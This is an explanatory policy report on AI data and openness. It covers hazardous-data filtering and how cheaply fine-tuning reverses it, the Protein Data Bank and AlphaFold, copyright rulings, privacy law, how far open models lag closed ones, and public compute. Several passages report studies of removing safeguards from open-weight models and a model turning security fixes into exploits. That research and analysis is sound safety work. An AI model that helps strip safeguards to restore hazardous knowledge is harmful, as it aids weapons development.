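Filtering is most valuable for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its other safeguards, usually by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller dataset). O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on hazardous-subject text for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The models resisted this more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training. They also still lacked the hazardous knowledge after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful text, quickly stopped working under the same harmless training. This matters in practice because companies often fine-tune open models.

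But 305 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the models' training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that someone with a suitable dataset could reverse the filter for under $100. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the main obstacle is getting the dataset. Theirs cost over $200,000 to create, including its tests, and a dangerous one might be harder to assemble.

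Filtering hazardous data out of a training set gives less protection when others can still get that data. Someone else can collect the pages a developer filtered out if they remain on the public web, but filtering could be a strong barrier if the data is secret or requires rare expertise to produce. Filtering and restrictions on access to dangerous datasets therefore work much better together.

Maiwald and colleagues, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, trained specialised models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences, with viral proteins removed. These models did worse than unfiltered ones on viral proteins and about as well on others, and the difference grew with model size. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the ability to predict viral sequences. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 and cost $47 to $79. Wei, Siegel and Henderson,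 in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, also found that fine-tuning could cheaply restore filtered knowledge in an open biological model. This weakness is worrying because biological models are among the specialised models most likely to be dangerous.

The most recent attempt to make filtering last longer is Glarou and Jaggi's *DETER* (November 2026). They filtered medical documents out of the training data and then used some of them to train against medical knowledge. An ordinary training step makes the correct next token more likely. After every 50 such steps, they took one step that made the correct token less likely, using one or more of the removed documents. They then measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers each model needed to predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

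At 1 billion parameters, the model with filtering alone needed about 100,000 tokens, and the one with DETER needed 2.09 million. This twentyfold improvement, up from threefold at 113 million parameters, came with little loss of general ability. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's original training data, and a single H100 running at 30% of its peak speed could process them in less than a minute.

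These token counts are not comparable with the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, where the models had to answer factual questions. Matching another model's average error on medical papers is probably much easier than recovering specific facts. Even so, the methods tested in all these experiments raise the cost of tampering, but that cost remains low. A DETER-style method also requires developers to keep the dangerous documents and train on them, so they would have to protect those documents from theft.

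### What filtering leaves in place

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on questions they could not otherwise answer. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages. They point out that a person who can find the passage may not need the model. That is reassuring for a simple lookup, but less so for an agent that can search for hundreds of documents and derive the answer by combining them. Removing documents from pretraining does little to stop such derivation.

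Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. A model needs specific facts to answer a technical question, but it can be rude or help with a harmful request without any special knowledge. Some models trained without toxic text have been easier to manipulate than models trained with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds filtering more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

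The most difficult trade-off concerns science. A narrow filter leaves in the general biology and chemistry from which a capable model might work out what was removed, while a broad one makes the model less useful to researchers. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, suppressing medicine also damaged the models' knowledge of biology, though less severely. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes confining sensitive knowledge to particular parameters during training. The developer could then keep a full version for trusted users and delete those parameters from the version it releases. Its experiments used only small models and harmless subjects, such as Spanish.

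Whoever decides what counts as hazardous can also use a filter for other purposes. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the same methods can remove historical events or political viewpoints from training data. A government could also influence foreign models by altering public data that their developers collect. A compute threshold carries much less of this risk because counting operations doesn't require judging what a document says. Publishing the filtering criteria would help people notice political censorship, but a detailed list of hazardous subjects could also guide an attacker.

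Outsiders know little about what companies filter. OpenAI disclosed that it had removed hazardous biosecurity material from the training data of its 2025 open-weight model. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies could do this work but are "incredibly secretive" about it (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). The *Beam Model Technical Report* discloses more than most about what Reflection filtered, but it leaves filters tailored to individual harms to future work. Reflection has already released Beam's weights, so any filter it adds will protect only later models.

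## Data as a public resource

Many supporters of data-centred policy care more about supplying data that models lack, such as labelled medical scans or text in languages with few speakers, than about filtering out hazardous material. They want governments to pay for this data. They argue that one dataset can serve any number of users, that markets produce too little shared data, and that public bodies already hold much of what developers need.

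### When public money makes sense

Data, unlike chips, can serve another user at almost no cost, so charging for it mostly excludes people who would have benefited. This is the strongest of the three arguments, though it has exceptions. A bank's fraud records give it less of an advantage once its rivals have them, and each extra copy of a medical file increases the risk of a leak.

Whether the claim about markets holds depends on who benefits from the data. Suppose a collection of labelled crop photographs costs $10 million to make and would be worth $500,000 to each of 50 companies. Together they would gain $25 million, but none would pay for it alone. A seller could charge each company $300,000 and make a profit, but only by finding enough buyers and stopping them from passing on copies. Markets do better when one customer gains enough to cover the whole cost, as when a large laboratory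 pays for licensed textbooks. Charities also fill some of the gap. Common Crawl, for example, gives its web archive away. Public money therefore adds most where the benefits are spread over many users with small budgets.

Public bodies hold the valuable data when it comes to weather observations, court judgments and, in many countries, health records, but much less so for web text or drug research. Berman and Burley estimate in *Protein Data Bank (PDB)* that drug companies keep secret at least a hundred thousand structures showing how proteins bind to other molecules. Public ownership also doesn't guarantee that data is usable. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British nonprofit, built a prototype library from more than 100,000 UK public datasets. Horton (2026) reports in *UK public data ‘not yet usable’ for AI* that the test raised serious concerns about the data's quality and accessibility.

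### The Protein Data Bank and AlphaFold

The usual example of a public dataset that proved valuable is the Protein Data Bank (PDB). A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Since 1971 the PDB has collected shapes that scientists worked out by experiment, mostly with X-rays, and shared them for free. By January 2025 it held more than 230,000.

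The archive is cheap to run. In 2023 its American branch budgeted about $7.5 million: $2.8 million to check and add new structures (about $420 for each one it processed), $2.2 million to preserve the archive (about $10 per stored structure) and $2.5 million to distribute it (about 30 cents per website visitor). The European and Asian branches have their own budgets.

Repeating the experiments would cost far more. RCSB PDB's *Impact*, a web page from the American branch, assumes an average of $100,000 per structure, which puts the total above $20 billion. The branch's annual budget is less than 0.04% of that. But the archive is cheap to run only because others, many of them public funders, paid for the experiments. A government that wanted a similar archive for battery materials might have to pay for the measurements as well.

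The archive needed deposit rules as well as money to become complete. Scientists at first deposited their structures voluntarily, and by the 1980s valuable data was at risk of being lost. Researchers petitioned to make deposit a condition of publication, and most journals eventually agreed. Since 2008, scientists who use X-rays have also had to submit their underlying measurements, so software can check each structure against the evidence. Staff then correct errors and store everything in one machine-readable format. This work is a large part of what made the archive suitable for AI.

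Most of the benefit goes to people who contributed nothing to the archive. Berman and Burley estimate that structural biologists now make up less than 1% of its users. Between 2010 and 2018, American regulators approved 171 new small-molecule drugs, and the archive held structures for about 88% of the proteins those drugs act on. Drug developers could therefore draw on it widely, though some of the drugs would surely have existed without it.

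The best-known beneficiary of the Protein Data Bank (PDB) is AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. In 2020 it won a contest to predict protein shapes that experimenters had found but not yet published. Its predictions were often about as accurate as lower-resolution experiments, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute have released over 200 million predicted structures, nearly 900 times as many as the PDB had collected in half a century.

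John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, called public data "essential", according to BioRN, a German network of life-science organisations. The model learned from the structures in the Protein Data Bank (PDB) and from public databases of related protein sequences. But other teams had the same archive and did much worse. DeepMind's first version won the 2018 protein-structure prediction contest with a score of roughly 60 out of 100 on the hardest proteins, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87 two years later. The archive grows by nearly 10% a year, according to RCSB PDB, so it was only about a fifth larger by then. Better algorithms probably explain most of the improvement between the two versions.

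AlphaFold 2 also depended on compute. It needed less than 10²³ FLOP, a modest amount, but even that was a serious obstacle for universities. Researchers at Columbia University and elsewhere needed computing power worth millions of dollars to reproduce the system openly. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* describes how they got it from drug companies that did not want to depend on Google. The resulting model, OpenFold, still predicted protein shapes surprisingly well when trained on a small part of the archive. New kinds of structures could therefore add much more than further structures of the same kind. Berman and Burley want drug companies to donate some of their secret structures, many of which no longer have commercial value.

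The archive was therefore necessary but not sufficient. It supplied the training examples, and the experimenters who fill it supplied the contest's answers. These conditions are unusually good because predicting a protein's shape is a precise question whose answer an experiment can check, whereas a collection of council minutes has no obvious question attached to it.

A 2017 study from Rutgers University put the economic value of public-sector use of the Protein Data Bank at $9.2 billion, more than 1,500 times the archive's federal funding. This estimate of the return calls for caution because Rutgers hosts the archive's American branch and the comparison leaves out the cost of the experiments that produced the data.

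### What governments have delivered

Governments now want to repeat this success in other fields, but their programmes fund quite different things:

| Programme | Main activity | Who gets access | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Data Union Strategy | Systems for sharing data within each industry | Companies and researchers, on the data holders' terms | Legal helpdesk open; most health data due from 2029 |
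| UK National Data Library | A national portal and five test projects | Anyone, for open datasets | Launched in June 2026 |
| India's AIKosh | A portal for datasets, models and tools | Mainly registered users | Over 5,500 datasets by December 2025 |
| China's National Data Administration | Standards, labelling centres and data markets | Depends on the owner; many datasets are for sale | Over 35,000 datasets reported in mid-2025 |
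| US Protein Data Bank | Checking, storing and distributing structures | Anyone, without restrictions | Over 230,000 structures in January 2025 |

The European Commission's *Data Union Strategy* (2025) builds on "data spaces", which give companies and public bodies in one field common rules for sharing data. The EU put €336 million into 14 of them between 2021 and 2024 and planned about €100 million more from 2026. New data labs would help organisations clean, combine and anonymise their data. In the Commission's example, a company that predicts faults in electric cars needs sensor readings from many manufacturers, who hesitate to share them. A data lab would let the company train its model on the readings without taking them off the manufacturers' systems.

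The manufacturers don't have to take part. EUREC's *Data Union Strategy* (2026), a response from an association of renewable-energy research centres, objects that the plan simplifies the rules but offers no incentives. The criticism is fair, because a carmaker has little reason to volunteer valuable readings. The PDB became comprehensive only after journals made deposit compulsory.

The European Commission has announced that one service it promised, a legal helpdesk for companies, is running. It also promised to make 30 million digitised cultural works available for AI training by the end of 2026. Researchers and developers will be able to reuse most health data from March 2029, and genetic data and some other kinds from March 2031. The strategy also cites 477 billion tokens of European-language text, which it describes as comparable to leading training datasets. That is equal to about 3.5%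 of the unique text in Beam's pretraining collection. It could noticeably improve a model's Estonian or Maltese, but would do little to relieve the general shortage of text.

Britain has committed over £100 million to its National Data Library, according to the UK government's *National Data Library* (2026). It is converting data.gov.uk, which has listed official datasets since 2010, into the new service. The library launched in June, according to Global Government Forum's *UK launches National Data Library with early years kickstarter project* (2026). The Government Digital Service's *About the National Data Library* describes two parts, a set of new pages and a directory. The UK government has also issued guidelines on preparing datasets for AI and is testing whether linked records could, for example, direct help with energy bills to the right households. *The National Data Library roadmap*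 (2026), which sets out the position in October, describes its longer-term items as aims, not commitments. Britain has so far built a better way to find data, but most of the work of improving and linking that data remains to be done.

India opened AIKosh in March 2025 as part of a national AI programme that also subsidises computing. Many of AIKosh's first datasets were for translating between Indian languages, a good use of public money because companies can earn little from serving speakers of smaller languages. India's statistics ministry has also begun to make official figures easier for AI tools to read. China set up its National Data Administration in 2023 and treats data more as an asset to trade. The agency promotes data exchanges and centres where workers label data. Neither country's dataset count is a good measure of quality, since a single well-checked archive like the PDB could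 be worth more than thousands of spreadsheets.

US science agencies fund many specialised archives, including the PDB, but the country has nothing quite like Britain's library. President Trump's Genesis Mission, announced in November 2025, directs the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers with federal scientific data.

### Richer and poorer countries

The Open Data Institute (ODI) examined 512 policy documents from 64 countries to see how prominently data featured in AI policies. Only a small group of countries emphasised data, and these were typically wealthier and already had strong open-data practices. Low- and middle-income countries generally paid it less attention, which the ODI fears could weaken their voice in global AI governance. Even countries that emphasised data often overlooked where it came from and what its licence allowed.

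The study measures what governments write, which may differ from what they do. A poor country might publish few AI policies and still run a good health database, and India, a lower-middle-income country, has built a large data programme. A correlation also cannot show whether wealth leads to data policies or whether both reflect a capable civil service. The ODI has a stake in the answer, since its funders pay it to promote data-centred AI.

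Its most worrying finding is that AI policies everywhere are paying less attention to open data. The GovLab's *Reimagining Data Access, Readiness, and Governance in the Age of AI* reports a similar warning from Stefaan Verhulst, who co-founded the American research centre. In September 2025 he said that open data was rapidly becoming harder to get and called this a "data winter". AI may be part of the cause, because organisations that once published data freely have more reason to withhold it if they expect AI companies to collect it all.

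### Trusts, commons, licences and bargaining

A government can make data widely available without owning it. In a data trust, people hand control of their data to a trustee with a legal duty to act in their interest. Patients with diabetes might let a trust decide which researchers may use their glucose readings, on what terms and for what fee. This saves each patient from judging every request, but the trustee needs funding, and a trustee funded by fees has a reason to approve too many requests.

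In a data commons, the people who contribute or use the data govern it together. The PDB works much like this, since panels of scientists set its standards. The GovLab's *Data Commons for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists 60 data commons for AI in more than 20 countries. The list shows that data commons are practical in many settings, but it doesn't show how many could survive without grants.

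Licensing lets owners keep control of their data while others pay for permission to use it. Britain plans a Creative Content Exchange, where AI developers could license digitised works from institutions such as the Imperial War Museums and the Natural History Museum. The trade association techUK reported that the pilot was due to start by summer 2026. Licensing works best for large collections with one owner, because negotiating with a million individual authors would cost more than most of their works are worth to a developer.

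Collective bargaining gives authors power that they lack individually. A book of 100,000 words comes to about 137,000 tokens, or one hundred-millionth of the 13.7 trillion unique tokens that Reflection collected for Beam. If a developer divided $1 billion among everyone whose text it used, in proportion to length, the book's author would receive $10. The author couldn't negotiate for more, because the model would be just as good without that book. A body representing nearly all authors could demand much more by threatening to withdraw all their work. Music societies already collect fees this way, but self-employed writers who agree on a price may break competition law, and somebody has to decide whether a page of poetry should earn more than a page of advertising.

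### What the courts have decided

Authors can bargain only if developers need their permission. In the United States, whether they do depends on "fair use", a rule that allows some copying without a licence. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for it.

On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used case summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing search tool. The purpose of the use and its effect on the market both weighed against ROSS, because its tool competed with Westlaw. According to The Rio Times, the court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so the ruling leaves the question open for generative AI.

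The case also shows how public data could reduce such disputes. Anyone may copy an American court's judgment, but Westlaw's editors wrote the summaries. If the courts had published good summaries of their own, ROSS could have trained on those.

Two federal judges in California ruled in June 2025 on whether training generative AI on copyrighted books is fair use, though neither ruling binds other courts. William Alsup held that Anthropic's training was fair use because it used the books for such a different purpose, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence of market harm. He added that training without permission would often be illegal, since a model could flood the market with competing books. Alsup rejected that argument, comparing it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write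 well.

Judges also disagree about lost licence fees. The trial judge in the ROSS case counted damage to a possible market for training data as harm. Both California judges refused to, partly because the reasoning is circular, since developers owe fees only if the law already requires permission.

Anthropic settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and a court gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement covered about 480,000 books, at roughly $3,000 each before legal fees. That is about 300 times the $10 in the example above, but Anthropic paid it to avoid a potentially ruinous trial over how it had obtained the books, so it isn't a market price for training data. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement. A developer that buys and scans a copy of each book could, on Alsup's reasoning, train on them for little more than the cover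 price. Authors and news publishers are still suing OpenAI and Microsoft, according to the Authors Alliance.

European law allows companies to copy works for data mining unless the owner has reserved the rights. In November 2026 an adviser to the EU's highest court, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, concluded that a chatbot may infringe publishers' rights when it uses online news to answer questions in real time. Pliauškaitė, in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, calls this the first generative AI case to reach that court. The opinion does not bind the judges, and it concerns answers rather than training. It could still help newspapers, because a chatbot needs each day's news, so publishers have more to sell than a one-off training licence.

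### Privacy, consent and who gains

The most useful public data is often the most personal. A hospital can replace names with codes, a technique called pseudonymisation, but someone who knows that a neighbour had twins in March and broke a hip in June may still find her record. Training on data that never leaves the hospital reduces this risk but does not remove it, since a model can memorise records, especially unusual ones. Patients with rare diseases are therefore among the most exposed, although a shared dataset could help them most.

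The EU is about to decide how much of this risk to accept. On 21 October, member states agreed a position that the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents as simplification and Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) describes as more AI training and less data protection. The Commission had proposed to exempt pseudonymised data from privacy law. The member states would largely keep the current definition of personal data, but would add rules on pseudonymisation intended to make AI training easier. Companies could also train on personal data without pseudonymising it if they had a "legitimate interest", although people could object. Objecting is most effective before training starts, because it is difficult to remove one person's influence from a finished model. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and will then negotiate with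 the member states.

Asking everyone for consent would be the most respectful approach, but people who agree may differ from people who refuse, so a medical model trained only on volunteers could work worse for everyone else. Ipsos' *National Data Library Report* (2026), prepared for the British government, draws on ten focus groups and ten interviews about the planned library. Participants strongly wanted to know who could use which data and for what purpose. A study that small can't show how many people feel this way, but the request is reasonable. A public register of approved uses would meet it at little cost and help people decide whether to object.

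Large companies may still gain the most from free data, because they have the chips and engineers to use it. DeepMind built AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank (PDB), an archive that others had paid for. It shared the predictions from AlphaFold 2, but when it later published the code for AlphaFold 3, it barred commercial use. The PDB's terms could not have prevented that.

Charging everyone for data would probably worsen the imbalance. Anthropic's settlement was less than a tenth of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but a bill of that size would bankrupt almost any start-up. A government could instead keep data free for researchers and small firms and charge large companies for bulk access, or require anyone who trains on a public archive to share some of the results. Either condition would need enforcing and might deter some useful projects. Neither would give universities the chips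 they need, which OpenFold's developers had to get from drug companies, so some supporters of public data also want public computing facilities.

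## Openness and public infrastructure

Many supporters of public data and public computing also want developers to release their finished models.

### Degrees of openness

A developer that calls its model open may have released very little of what went into it. If the developer publishes only the weights, anyone can run the model or train it further, but outsiders can't see what data it was trained on. The training code shows how the developer filtered the data and trained the model. With the training data, outsiders can check whose writing it contains, or whether it includes questions from tests used to evaluate the model. Open science also covers records of the work, such as checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), which let other researchers study how an ability developed.

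In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) treats openness as a spectrum and reserves "open source" for models that come with their training data and code.

| Model | Developer | What the developer has published |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic (US) | No weights, code or data; customers use it over the internet |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | Weights |
| Nemotron | Nvidia (US) | Weights and much of the training data |
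| Apertus 1.5 | Swiss public institutions | Weights, training code, data and checkpoints |
| Olmo 3 | Allen Institute for AI (US) | Weights, training code, data and checkpoints |

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the most capable open-weight model. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Reflection's Beam is similarly open, although Reflection described its data in more detail than most developers do.

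Apertus and Olmo are at the open end of the range. *Olmo 3* lets researchers trace a model's chain of reasoning back to the text it was trained on. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) adds "open values" to the usual list of open components, meaning that the developers publish the charter of principles they used to shape the model's behaviour.

### The dispute over training data

The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. To meet it, a developer must release the weights, the code and "data information", which is a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer doesn't have to publish the data itself.

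One reason is that anyone who distributes a large dataset internationally has to deal with privacy law, copyright, patents and trade secrets, as the Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* points out. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, also from the Initiative, argues that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of systems trained on open data, while closed systems could train on anything.

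Critics think the definition lets developers hide the most important ingredient, the data. *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data* objects that the Open Source Initiative treats these critics as extremists for seeking the freedoms its own software definition has required for decades. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024) takes a middle position. It welcomes a clear statement of what does not count as open source, but considers the data question unsettled.

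The Open Source Initiative's argument is convincing for medicine, where a hospital could describe the records behind a diagnostic model but could never publish them. The argument is weaker for general text, because the first Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens of openly available material, compared with 23.8 trillion for Beam. That is not a tiny niche, though Xu and colleagues admit that fully open models are still less capable than open-weight ones.

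Most developers don't meet even the weaker standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data information the definition requires.

### How far behind open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one at the start of December 2026. The estimate uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a common scale for models released at different times. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, had 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind.

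The lag grows until someone releases a better open model. On 4 November, when Moonshot published Kimi's weights, it was only 64 days.

Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for January to May 2026, using its own index of many tests. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. This method favours open models because it counts a statistical near-tie as catching up. When Epoch required the open model to score strictly higher, the average rose to six months.

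Public tests may also overstate the abilities of open models, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Mowshowitz judged in *On Kimi K3* that K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was probably six months behind when Moonshot announced it. Raschka's method puts the same model 95 days behind.

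Three months is therefore best read as the low end of the range. The lag also depends on the type of task. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives K3.1 Pro a score of 65.7% on a test of coding agents, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and just behind Claude Opus 5.5. Mozilla reports that Claude Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points on professional tasks graded by experts. A lead of that size means that graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time.

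None of these figures counts unreleased models, so the true gap is larger.

### Whether openness weakens the race

Supporters of openness argue that there is less reason to race if everyone soon has what the winner has. Open models are widely used. In a 2026 survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Mozilla also describes East African farmers who diagnose cassava diseases with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. A company selling access over the internet could not easily serve them.

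Openness also lets outsiders scrutinize models. They can test a closed model only by asking it questions, and the company can change it at any time. With open weights they can examine the model's internal workings, and with open data they can run filtering experiments like those in *Deep Ignorance*.

The duplicated effort that open datasets save is easier to measure. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a language model that is strong in Korean and was trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens. About 70% of those tokens came from datasets that Nvidia had published with its Nemotron models, so the developers did not have to collect and clean nearly 9 trillion tokens themselves.

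But these benefits don't show that openness slows anyone down. According to Epoch, open models have been three or four months behind the leading models on average since 2023, yet the four largest cloud and internet companies still increased their investment by 84% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. They might have spent more if nobody had been able to catch up, or less if they had felt secure in their lead. A laboratory that expects a free model to match its own within four months has less to gain from each advance but more reason to hurry towards the next.

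Openness could spread the benefits of AI but also make the race more dangerous, because it lets more developers get close to the frontier. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster.

### Imitation and irreversible release

Opponents argue that open release helps rivals catch up. Someone who downloads a model's weights can start where its developer stopped. Xu and colleagues made Apertus 1.5 by training the 70-billion-parameter Apertus on 2 trillion more tokens, about 13% of the number used in the original pretraining. This taught the model to handle images and audio. The Swiss team was improving its own model, but the licence would have let anyone else do the same.

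Keeping models closed doesn't prevent imitation, though. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eleventh of its speculative figure for GPT-5. Less than six months after GPT-5, K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index, compared with GPT-5's 150. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, they alone would have taken more than two years to make up an elevenfold difference. The discrepancy may be partly due to tuning to public tests, an error in the estimate for GPT-5, or distillation from closed models. Mowshowitz considers the later K3 "somewhat distilled".

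A more serious problem is that nobody can undo a release. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can block some requests or withdraw the model. It can't do either with an open model once thousands of people have downloaded the weights.

Moonshot tried to deal with this in advance by removing material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports how the models did on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws. K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, the released K3.1 Pro solved 81%, and a version trained with the material left in solved 90.5%. Removing the material therefore eliminated less than a fifth of the improvement over K3, and users may be able to restore some of the lost ability by training the model further.

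Moonshot also offered K3.1 Pro through its own service for 12 days before publishing the weights. A delay like this is an easy safeguard, because the company can still cancel the release if users discover something alarming. However, many organisations take much longer than 12 days to repair their software.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment that demonstrates this danger. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes had been published but not yet sent to users.

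Open models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used the earlier GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems during a test in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, which rates companies' safety practices, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example, a hospital cannot adapt as quickly as a criminal gang, which can change tactics in a week.

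Papadatos has the better argument about hospitals, but the lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders some time. In April 2026, AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, in two closed models. Epoch estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. If that lag held, anyone could have downloaded a model with comparable skills by October or November. In the meantime, software makers could use the closed models to find flaws in their own software, if the AI companies gave them access.

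### Who owns the computers

Widder, West and Whittaker question whether releasing a model gives power to the people who download it, as both sides tend to assume. *Open (For Business)* (2023) accepts that openness makes AI systems easier to inspect, reuse and extend, but argues that it does little to spread power, because a few companies still control the compute, data and labour needed to build and run large models. Openness can even strengthen those companies, since outsiders improve their products for free and get used to their tools.

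Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, for example, fill 2.8 terabytes when stored at one byte per parameter, which is the entire memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, they would still need ten. Most people who use the model will have to rent those chips. In Mozilla's survey, the obstacle to using open models that developers named most often was the cost of infrastructure or compute, but only 27% named it, and 26% named security, privacy or compliance.

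Renting an open model still gives users more choice than renting a closed one, because several companies can offer the same weights and compete on price. Huawei has also adapted K3.1 Pro to run on its own chips, so users don't necessarily depend on Nvidia. The critique applies more strongly to training. In July, the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, and Motif 3's free data came from a company that sells more chips when more people train models.

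### What public facilities can supply

Supporters of public computing reply that governments can own the machines. Switzerland's national supercomputing centre already does, and its Alps computer trained Apertus. The usual rule of thumb gives the compute for the original 70-billion-parameter model and for the extra training that produced version 1.5:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

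6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 0.84 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The first figure is close to the developers' own estimate of 6.7 × 10²⁴. The total, about 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is just below the European Union's threshold for systemic risk and about a seventieth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Renting that much compute would cost roughly $5 million or $36 million at the two sets of prices used earlier.

Training the original Apertus took more compute than Epoch estimates for Kimi K2.5. Public facilities can therefore supply enough compute to pretrain a strong model, and if public models are weaker, a shortage of chips can't be the only reason. Other possible reasons are that Apertus uses all its parameters on every token, which takes more compute, and that its developers left out text whose owners objected. Commercial laboratories also invest heavily in reinforcement learning.

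Running the hardware takes practice as well. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes storage bottlenecks and unstable network connections that engineers had to fix before a scientific supercomputer could train a model of this size. The chips in Alps also come from Nvidia, so researchers who use a public facility instead of a cloud company still depend on the chipmaker.

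### The scale of public provision

The United States mostly gives researchers access to computers that others own. The National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in January 2024, with partners including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, and is becoming permanent, according to GovExec (2026). Bruch (2026) reports that the National Science Foundation has awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run it. The award pays for coordination and support, not computing, but the ambition still looks modest compared with a full version, which a federal task force estimated in 2023 would cost $2.6 billion over six years.

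Relying on AI companies as partners also limits how far the programme can answer Widder, West and Whittaker's critique, because a company that donates compute can stop donating it.

In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for at least seven AI "gigafactories", large computing centres for training and running advanced models. According to Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website, public funding will provide up to €10 billion, and private investors are expected to provide another €20 billion. According to Euronext, the Commission originally planned five gigafactories but raised the number because so many countries were interested. Bidding closed on 12 November, and the Commission expects to name the winners in early 2027.

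The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories* calculates that the big American technology companies will spend about 20 times as much in a single year, while Europe's money has to last for several. Anthropic alone owes about twice the gigafactories' total budget in compute payments over twelve months.

At the same rental prices, €10 billion would pay for at least a few hundred training runs the size of Apertus, but fewer than twenty runs of 10²⁷ FLOP, which is probably near today's frontier. That sum could give many universities and small companies the means to train useful models, but it would not let Europe match every American laboratory.

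Whether the gigafactories will count as public infrastructure is less clear. Technology companies, cloud providers and investors can all join the bidding groups. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (2026), the EU body in charge of the call, describes the public funding as an "anchor customer", meaning that governments promise to buy computing time so that private investors will risk their money. Each public euro therefore builds more, but the investors will expect a return, and a start-up with little money may have to compete with a bank for computing time.

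### Proposals for public AI

Proposals for "public AI" go beyond subsidised chips. Sitaraman and Pascal (2024), in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, want the American government to fund, own and operate AI systems, and to regulate private providers more like utilities. A more centralised proposal, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory, would pool several countries' money in one institution. Xu and colleagues favour openly documented models built by public institutions, as an alternative to depending on a few providers.

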